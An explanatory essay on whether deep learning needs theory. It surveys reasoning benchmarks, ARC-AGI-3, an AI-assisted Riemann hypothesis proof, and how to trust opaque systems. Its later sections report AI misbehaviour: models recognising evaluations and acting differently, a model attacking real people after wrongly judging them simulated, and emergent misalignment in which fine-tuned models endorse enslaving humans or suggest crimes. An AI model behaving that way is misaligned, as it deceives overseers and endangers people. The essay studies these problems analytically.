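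Weather forecasting supports Andrews on the main point. People chose the 20 variables in FourCastNet, and a physical model helped produce every number it trained on. Zhang and colleagues say that such models use no knowledge of physical principles, which is therefore true of the networks' design but not of their data. However, Andrews uses "theory" to mean any prior conception of the subject. A network can depend on theory in that sense without containing a law that anyone could read, so Andrews's argument doesn't answer the complaint that the system lacks knowledge.

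### Where nobody has the equations

Most uses of deep learning have no counterpart to HRES, because nobody has equations for who will repay a loan or what a sentence means. The weather results suggest that lacking such equations is less of a handicap than critics have supposed, since learned models outperformed physical ones on ordinary days and, on the best current evidence, on many record-breaking days.

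Such a field has no physical model to check a learned model against. ECMWF runs physical and learned weather models side by side, and a chemist can simulate a doubtful binding site. Physical models can also produce storms stronger than any on record, which engineers could add to the training data, as both Sun's and Zhang's groups suggest. A bank can't simulate an unprecedented kind of recession with similar confidence. It also has no theory for identifying which past recessions share a mechanism with the next one, whereas meteorologists could say that Pacific and Atlantic cyclones share one.

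But the removal experiment needs no equations. A bank could retrain its lending network without the years of its worst recession and then test it on those years. If the network failed, the bank would know not to rely on it in a recession worse than any in its records. If it passed, the bank would know that training on milder years was enough to predict that recession, though the next one might have a different cause.

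## Whether language models reason beyond their training data

The developer of a large language model can't easily run the kind of removal experiment a bank could, because the training data include most public text and nobody knows everything in them. Before we can find out whether such a model can reason about problems outside its training data, we have to decide which problems count as outside.

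### What counts as new

Almost every question put to a language model is new if taken literally. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a model that multiplies two of them correctly has almost certainly never seen that product before, though it has seen a great deal of multiplication. The question is out of distribution if we describe it as this particular product but in distribution if we describe it as a multiplication, and the definition of "out of distribution" doesn't specify which description to use.

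The second stage of training makes it even harder to say what lies beyond the training data. After a model has learned to predict text, developers have it attempt many tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming problems, and train it to make the successful attempts more likely. The model's own attempts become training data, so the data changes as the model improves and can include solutions that no person wrote.

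It is more useful to ask how a problem differs from familiar ones. It may be an old problem with superficial changes, such as different names or numbers or an added irrelevant detail. It may need a familiar method but many more steps. Or it may be a new kind of problem, for which the training data contain no worked method. Someone who understands long division can handle new wording and, with patience, more digits, but that understanding doesn't prepare them to invent calculus.

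Researchers can avoid uncertainty about the training data by training a model themselves. In 2025 Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University did this with small language models, in a set-up they named DataAlchemy. The models learned to transform short strings of letters, such as by moving each letter thirteen places along the alphabet or shifting every letter one position within the string, and to write out the intermediate steps. They were almost perfect on combinations of operations that were in their training data, but got practically nothing right on a new combination of the same operations. They also failed on strings that were longer or shorter than the training strings, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to the familiar length. Changing the format of the question lowered accuracy too.

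Zhao and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning in language models is a "mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution. Their experiment shows that a model can write out plausible steps without having learned a general procedure. It is weaker evidence about large models, because the networks were tiny and trained only on letter puzzles. A little more training on the new combinations also quickly fixed the failures. As with photographs, breadth of training may matter most, and the experiment deliberately excluded it.

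### The same problem in new words

The best-known test of whether models rely on surface form uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. If a model had learned how to solve the problems, the new versions should have been no harder than the originals.

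Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. Accuracy varied from one set of versions of the questions to another, by more than 12 percentage points for one model. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of this range. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also proposed that language models imitate solutions they have seen rather than reason logically.

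Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. One difficulty is that the experiment had only 100 original questions. A model that would get 80% right in the long run can easily score 76% or 84% on a set of that size. Generating 50 versions of each question doesn't give 5,000 independent questions, because a problem that is hard in one version is usually hard in the others.

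The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in half of the eight models. One of them, phi-2, stopped doing worse on the new versions when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. Only two of the eight seemed to depend purely on patterns from their training data.

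A drop in performance that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and a model with a general method for addition should be able to add larger numbers. But making arithmetic errors is different from failing to recognize which calculation a problem requires. The original result is therefore weak evidence for a claim about language models in general, and both studies used models that are now old.

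Another of Mirzadeh's experiments, which added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, has held up better. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

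The extra clause makes the question longer, adds a number and suggests a calculation, and any of these could explain the drop in accuracy. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates them by comparing different kinds of extra clause. A clause of the same length with no digits had no measurable effect. A clause that used the same number harmlessly, as if Oliver had taken the number 5 bus, lowered accuracy by 5.2 points when the model wrote out its steps. The misleading clause lowered it by about twice as much. So roughly half of the drop comes from the stray number and the rest from the suggestion that the number matters.

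Nearly every number in a school word problem is needed for the answer, so using all the numbers is a shortcut, like recognizing a cow by the grass behind it. Children learn this shortcut too. In a well-known French study from around 1980, young pupils were told that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Most calculated an answer from the numbers of animals.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, resist such distractions better but not completely. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that when irrelevant details were added to problems in Bengali, one small standard model's score fell from 53.7% to 13.0%, while small reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and wrote about five times as much text. The strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better, since the models tested were small and Bengali has much less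 training text than English.

### More steps of the same kind

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by much the same group at Apple, tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on problems with longer solutions. It used four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length.

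The models solved small versions of the puzzle, but their accuracy collapsed on larger ones, and they got nothing right with ten discs. Near the point of collapse, they also began to reason for less time, though they had room for more. Giving them the correct method in the question hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen, who wrote the best-known reply, objected that the models had to print every move. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, and a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move, which isn't enough. Lawsen also pointed out that the scoring counted models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. When Lawsen asked models for a program that would solve the fifteen-disc puzzle, they wrote one that worked.

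These objections explain the failures in the hardest cases, but ten discs take only 1,023 moves, which fit easily within the output limit. Small errors could account for much of the collapse at ten discs. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will finish seven discs without a mistake 88% of the time, ten discs 36% of the time and fifteen discs practically never. On a graph, this would look like a sudden loss of ability, even though the error rate per move stays the same. People copying out a thousand moves would make mistakes too.

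The length of the solution can't explain why Claude 3.7 could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river crossing with three pairs of people, which takes 11 moves. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models had probably seen far more written about it than about this version of the river crossing. The Apple researchers thought so too, and on this point they were probably right about the models of 2025.

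Asking for a program also changes what the test measures. The Hanoi program is in many textbooks, so writing it shows knowledge of the method, not the ability to carry it out for a thousand steps. For most practical purposes this distinction hardly matters, because a computer can run the program, but it does matter for work that no program can do.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by François Chollet, presents solvers with new kinds of problem. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People found these puzzles manageable, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a study showing that people could solve every ARC-AGI-2 task with no prior training.

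Commercial models had effectively saturated both versions by March 2026, according to The Decoder. The annual competition is harder because entries must run offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026.

A system can make progress on these puzzles without being trained on the web. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Case and Danger used no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public tasks using about 30 seconds of CPU time per task. It did better when combined with the neural system that had won in 2025, much as Marcus would have predicted.

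ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the tests, says that nobody can memorise the games used for scoring because they are hidden. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game in no more actions than people needed.

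At launch the best model scored 0.51%, and in July the best score, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was only 7.78%. Scores then rose very quickly. The table gives the scores reported in Faisal and in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next.

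| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The low scores in July were therefore partly due to forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. ARC Prize reasonably keeps the standard harness because it compares all companies' models in the same way, but the 7.78% score understated what the model could work out.

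How the models succeed matters more here than their score. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra built compact symbolic models of the unfamiliar games, writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had made models do this deliberately. In their harness a model writes the rules of the game as a program, checks whether the program reproduces everything that has happened so far, revises it if not, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in the ordinary way and 95.35% in this harness, with exactly the same weights. (Games that went badly got a second run at a higher setting, and the better score counted, which flatters the result somewhat.)

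The program is explicit knowledge that no engineer supplied. Both the critics who said that intelligent systems need stated rules and those who said that people shouldn't supply them can cite this result as support. The program may still be wrong. It could fit all the moves so far and fail on the next level, just as the straight line fit both measurements of the falling stone but was the wrong rule.

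The novelty of the games is debatable. ARC Prize has published 25 of them, and developers have had months to train on similar ones. The hidden games have their own rules, but their format was no longer new by December. Success on them is strong evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules within a familiar type of task. ARC Prize is now preparing a fourth version to test whether systems can create new ideas rather than only apply known ones.

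### The Riemann hypothesis

Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test, because their answers are not in the training data. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, which concerns the zeta function. For large enough s, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is ½.

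This controls how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the true number, 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't exceed about 550, and the limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number.

Before 2026, computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros of the Riemann zeta function and found every one where the Riemann hypothesis predicts. Checking more zeros could not rule out an exception further along, which would require a proof.

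On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), he posted the proof as code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step, along with a four-page note rather than a conventional paper.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people ran the 17 million lines and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement, since a correct proof of a slightly different statement would not prove the hypothesis. Several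 independently written checkers then checked the exported proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also ran checks at the University of Waterloo, and his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an independent checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on.

This refutes the claim that such systems can only recombine known answers, since nobody had the answer. A critic can still argue that they recombine known techniques, and Rubinstein's guide to the proof lists published results that the proof uses. But human proofs also build on earlier results, so recombination in that sense is hardly a limitation.

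A more serious caution is that Alpöge is an expert who worked on the proof with Claude, so the proof is evidence about a person and a system together. Another is that one success doesn't tell us how often such attempts fail. But the proof isn't an isolated case. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. According to the conjecture, if no single line holds two parts of the network together, some collection of loops runs along every line exactly twice. The same model scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. Nguyen uses the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that solve research problems but also answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The example is a good reason not to infer that a system will succeed or fail at one task from its result on another.

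### What the checker contributes

Proofs are also an unusually favourable case, because a checker rejects every false step. Without a checker, small errors accumulate, as in Cyc's long chains of mostly true rules. A system that gets 99.99% of its steps right would complete a 100,000-step argument without a mistake only about once in 22,000 attempts.

With a checker, a system that finds a valid step only once in ten tries can discard the other nine. It then needs about a million tries to produce 100,000 steps, and the finished proof contains no errors. The checker doesn't show which direction to search in, and a million valid steps may lead nowhere, so finding the route still calls for something like insight. But the reliability of the result no longer depends on how often the system makes mistakes.

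That reliability depends on explicit knowledge. People wrote down the rules of logic, the axioms and the definitions in Mathlib, and anyone can read them. Lenat and Marcus proposed a similar combination, in which a learned system suggests and a logical one checks. This example doesn't support the stronger view that the learned system itself must contain readable rules, since whatever Claude knows about number theory is in its weights.

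The checkers could have errors. Two of those used on Alpöge's proof come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The people who ran the checks also used an exported copy that could not execute hidden code. With these precautions, a mistake is most likely to be in the statement of the theorem, so experts had to examine it. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, but in most other work, writing an exact statement of what counts as correct would be a large part of the job.

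The proof also shows that an argument can be explicit without being understood. Every line is available to read, but two days after the release nobody could explain it in ordinary mathematical terms. Rubinstein's guide, then 265 pages long and written with the help of three AI systems, reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements but did not fully prove any of them, relying on the Lean code for the rest. A 76,000-line version of the proof followed on 25 November, which should make it easier to explain. Until mathematicians finish that work, they know the hypothesis is true and have a complete argument for it, but most of them couldn't tell a colleague why it is true. Rahimi complained of methods that work without an explanation, whereas this proof has a full explanation that is too long for anyone to take in.

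### Work that no program can mark

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI systems' performance on tasks with checkable results and their performance on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that most measurements of progress use tasks that a computer can mark, which is where progress is fastest.

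Kapoor and colleagues' main evidence is a trial in which leading AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The team calls these first results and plans to repeat the trial with newer models and better harnesses. There is good reason to do so, because changing the harness turned failure into success on ARC-AGI-3.

We would expect this gap because training by trial and error requires a way to tell success from failure. Lean can check proofs, and test suites can check many programs, millions of times for very little money. No comparable check exists for whether a research project was worth starting. Developers can use human judges or other models, but people are slow, and a model trained on a judge's ratings may learn to produce what the judge rates highly instead of what is good. The gap may narrow if developers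 find better ways to judge such work, or if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Some carry-over seems likely because planning and noticing one's own mistakes are useful in both, but the rejected papers suggest that it was still insufficient by 2026.

Open-ended work is also harder to measure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition of any kind. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presents her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works differently from human intelligence. A person who passes a difficult exam can usually do easier things as well, but the same score may not show that a machine can. Mitchell recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they can't ask their subjects how they reached an answer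 either.

One of Mitchell's examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and his owner sincerely believed in his ability. But when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, Hans failed. Hans had been watching for the small movements people made when he reached the right number. More questions of the original kind would not have revealed this, because he would have kept answering them correctly.

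The experiment with the number 5 bus is a control like Pfungst's. Changing the harness is another, and it can expose the opposite mistake of overlooking an ability the system has. A checked proof needs no such control, because it is valid however the system found it. But inferring from the proof that Claude can also plan a research project does require one, because that is a claim about ability.

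## How far to trust a system nobody can fully explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and in 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Scientists still don't fully understand how general anaesthetics make people unconscious, but few patients would refuse an operation for that reason. So not knowing why something works is not by itself a reason to avoid relying on it.

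Doctors rely on such drugs because of their record in patients, but that record covers only some patients. From 1957 a German company sold thalidomide as an exceptionally safe sedative, because even a large overdose rarely killed anyone. Nobody had properly tested its use in early pregnancy, and it caused severe deformities in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it then.

Knowing how something works helps, but it doesn't replace a record of its results. Vane's discovery that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins explained why the drug can damage the stomach, since prostaglandins also protect the stomach's lining. But it didn't show that aspirin can endanger children with flu or chickenpox. Doctors found that out around 1980 by comparing children who had Reye's syndrome, a rare disease of the liver and brain, with children who didn't.

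### Three kinds of rigour

Medicine also works with incomplete explanations, so Nguyen asks why people call deep learning alchemy and don't say the same of medicine. The answer uses a division of rigour into three kinds:

- *Conceptual rigour* means using clear terms, for instance stating what "intelligence" refers to.
- *Epistemic rigour* means establishing knowledge, through results that others can reproduce, predictions and explanations.
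- *Operational rigour* means making systems work reliably in use, through testing, monitoring and sound design.

Nguyen gives two reasons for the different treatment. First, a medical researcher can usually assign a question to a level, such as the molecule or the cell, and study it there, but when a network does something odd, the cause may lie in its neurons, its layers, the training procedure or the data, and researchers have no systematic way to tell which. Second, a molecule has a chemical formula, while the features a network learns are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning.

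The point about features is weaker than it was. Researchers have found combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts, and Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most single neurons also have one main function. Two other differences seem at least as important. Patients' bodies work in much the same way, so a trial on some people is informative about others. Aspirin is also the same molecule it was in 1899, so every patient adds to a single record, whereas developers replace a language model within months and have to start a new record.

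According to Nguyen, operational rigour in aeronautics keeps a machine within limits that theory already describes. AI often has no such theory, so operational rigour "substitutes for it". Nguyen thinks this may be enough for building more capable systems but not for alignment, which means making a system's aims match what its designers or humanity want. Alignment includes ensuring that a system never does certain things, and no number of successful tests can prove that it never will.

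### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a system passes 3,000 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at a higher rate the chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise that limit to about 1 in 630.

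This calculation requires no theory of how the system works, so it applies to parachutes as well as neural networks. But showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Even a low rate can mean many failures if the system is used often enough. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day and fails on 1 in 1,000 fails 100,000 times a day.

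The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the system's future use. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the trials. The system might fail on all of these, so the limit on its overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, even if it never failed in the trials. The assumption also fails when someone sets out to misuse a chatbot, because an attacker can try thousands of phrasings and needs only one that gets past the safeguards.

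### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but language models can learn to recognise tests from training. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked in several ways which came from tests. Each model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76 and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

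Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures indicate what a model can detect, not what it detects unprompted. The real transcripts came from public collections, and every judge rated those written by Claude models as more like real use. The scores therefore depend partly on which model wrote the transcripts.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Anyone judging by unprompted remarks alone would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

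Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. The same paper cites an experiment in which researchers strengthened or weakened models' awareness of being tested. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the change varied from model to model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. After Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

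If a system recognises 90% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 of its 3,000 clean trials provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. The upper limit they place on its failure rate is 1 in 100, and the testers don't know which 300 trials count.

### Proof in place of sampling

Formal verification proves that a system meets a stated condition for every input in some range, rather than testing a sample of inputs. For example, a neuron might compute 2x₁ − x₂ and return zero if the result is negative. For every x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and every x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, the output must lie between 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. By carrying such ranges through all of a network's layers, an engineer can sometimes prove that no small change to a photograph's pixels will change its label.

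The ranges tend to become too wide in deep networks, because the simple method ignores how values vary together. If a later neuron subtracts this output from an exact copy of it, the true result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. More exact methods need far more computation. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used one to prove properties of 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

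According to Nguyen, formal verification today covers robustness to small, bounded changes in the input, safety conditions for some network-controlled machines, and model outputs that a proof checker can examine. It is either hard to apply to modern architectures or requires an exact statement of what counts as correct. Engineers can specify that no pixel changes by more than 1%, but nobody can yet express a requirement like "gives no harmful advice" in a form that a computer could check.

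For some actions, an engineer can leave the network unverified and verify a simple program that checks its actions before they take effect. If that program blocks every payment above £500, the engineer can prove from a few lines of code that no single payment will exceed that limit, whatever the network does. The limit is explicit knowledge, written as a rule outside the network. This method doesn't stop the network from writing a harmful sentence, or from making a thousand payments of £499 unless someone thought to limit the total.

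### Insecure code and harmful answers

People can only build safeguards and tests for dangers they have thought of. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a failure that few people would have thought to look for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't warn the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. A 2026 version of the study, in *Nature*, reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

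A model trained on insecure code can become malicious in general, when one would expect it only to write insecure code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Before publishing, the team that discovered it asked other researchers to rate a list of possible results, and they found the real one highly surprising. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that people's concept of the training task, "producing insecure code", is quite different from their concept of the result, "being generally evil".

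*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear in the controls, which used secure code or insecure code presented as educational. So the model must have learned from something other than the code itself, most obviously what the code implied about whoever supplied it.

The effect also appears outside programming. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 26.8% of cases after narrow training on medicine, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports. Rates from different studies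 aren't directly comparable because the questions and graders differ.

The leading explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of such patterns that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while adding them to the model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

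These interventions are good evidence that the patterns help cause the behaviour, but several findings complicate the story:

- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the patterns to web texts about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those texts did not reliably cause misalignment, but invented questions and answers based on them did.
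- Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some affected models gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned. (A deceitful character might do that too.)
- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart.
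- *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this kind of research, reports misaligned answers in 4.5 to 5.9% of cases after training on odd but harmless preferences. Another team had found 4.0% after training on misaligned code.

The last result suggests that unusual training data in general causes some of the effect, though rates around 30% need a further cause. Wang and colleagues got similar results with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of safety training during fine-tuning is at best a partial explanation.

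Emergent misalignment is a clear case in which makers' ignorance mattered. A company that fine-tuned a model on flawed code and then tested only its coding would have missed the problem. But ordinary questions revealed it, and Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused by training the model on about 200 harmless examples. They could also sometimes detect misalignment from the toxic persona pattern before their ordinary tests showed it, so partial understanding was already useful.

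### Alchemy and superintelligence

In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. By superintelligence they mean an AI that far exceeds people at practically all mental work. The chapter on how AI companies approach alignment is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11*.

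Another page of the book's supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, compares AI companies to OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible. OceanGate relied on sensors to warn of damage to the hull. In 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, objected that the hull could fail within milliseconds, and the company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain, but nobody treated it as an emergency. After a few more successful dives, the hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

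Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that measurements are of little use without a theory of which readings indicate danger. Builders of ordinary submarines learned partly from wrecks, they argue, but nobody would be left to learn from a failed superintelligence. They think current plans for alignment won't work, just as none of the half a dozen ways to make gold that alchemists proposed in the year 1100 was going to work.

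That comparison assumes that alignment is like making gold, which is the point in dispute. Alchemists failed to make gold, but they did make dyes, acids and glass without a correct theory, and alignment could be more like making glass. The submersible is a better example, though OceanGate also ignored a remedy that required no new theory. Lochridge had refused to approve dives with people aboard until someone had scanned the hull for flaws.

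Their conclusion holds only if a superintelligence built this way would end up with aims incompatible with human survival and be able to act on them. Its weaker predecessors would also have to fail to show the danger in a form that people could recognise and correct. The makers' ignorance makes these conditions harder to rule out but doesn't establish them. Someone who can't predict how a system will behave can't be certain that it will be fatal either. But a risk far short of certainty would be reason enough not to build it, since hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing.

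Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) takes the milder view stated in its title. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that when a model misbehaves in an experiment, it may only be role-playing an AI from stories. They reply that engineers who can't tell a real warning from role-play will be tempted to dismiss both.

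### Interpretability before power

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees that the ignorance is dangerous but thinks researchers can remedy it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argues that because nobody understands a model's internal mechanisms, nobody can reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Asking a model whether it is deceptive is unreliable, because a deceptive model could lie. Opacity also causes more ordinary problems. In mortgage lending, the law can require an explanation for each decision, which prevents lenders from using such models at all.

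The proposed remedy is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. As a small step towards it, Anthropic had one team plant a flaw in a model and other teams look for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Amodei thought such a scan was likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035, but that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, which would make the scan years too late. He proposed speeding up interpretability research, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and using export controls on chips to gain time. Anthropic also set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

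This plan works only if dangerous tendencies leave traces that researchers can recognise, even in situations they haven't tested. Developers must also be willing to hold back a profitable model if a scan finds a problem. OceanGate kept diving despite a warning reading from its submersible. The toxic persona is encouraging evidence that such traces exist, but researchers found it by comparing the original model with versions they already knew were misaligned. A scan of a new model would have to find problems without that prior knowledge.

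### Testing, monitoring and gradual release

LeCun's examples from the history of technology suggest that engineers can make AI safe as they did other machines, by testing it, watching it in use and correcting what goes wrong. The history of steam boilers partly supports this. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and within a few years the state adopted strict rules for boilers. Engineers could learn from such disasters because each one was local and left time to change the next design.

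Gradual release also helps with part of the statistical problem, because early users supply real requests. Suppose a developer estimates from trials that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The developer can allow 10,000 uses, expect at most about ten failures if those uses resemble the trials, and study the failures before releasing the system more widely.

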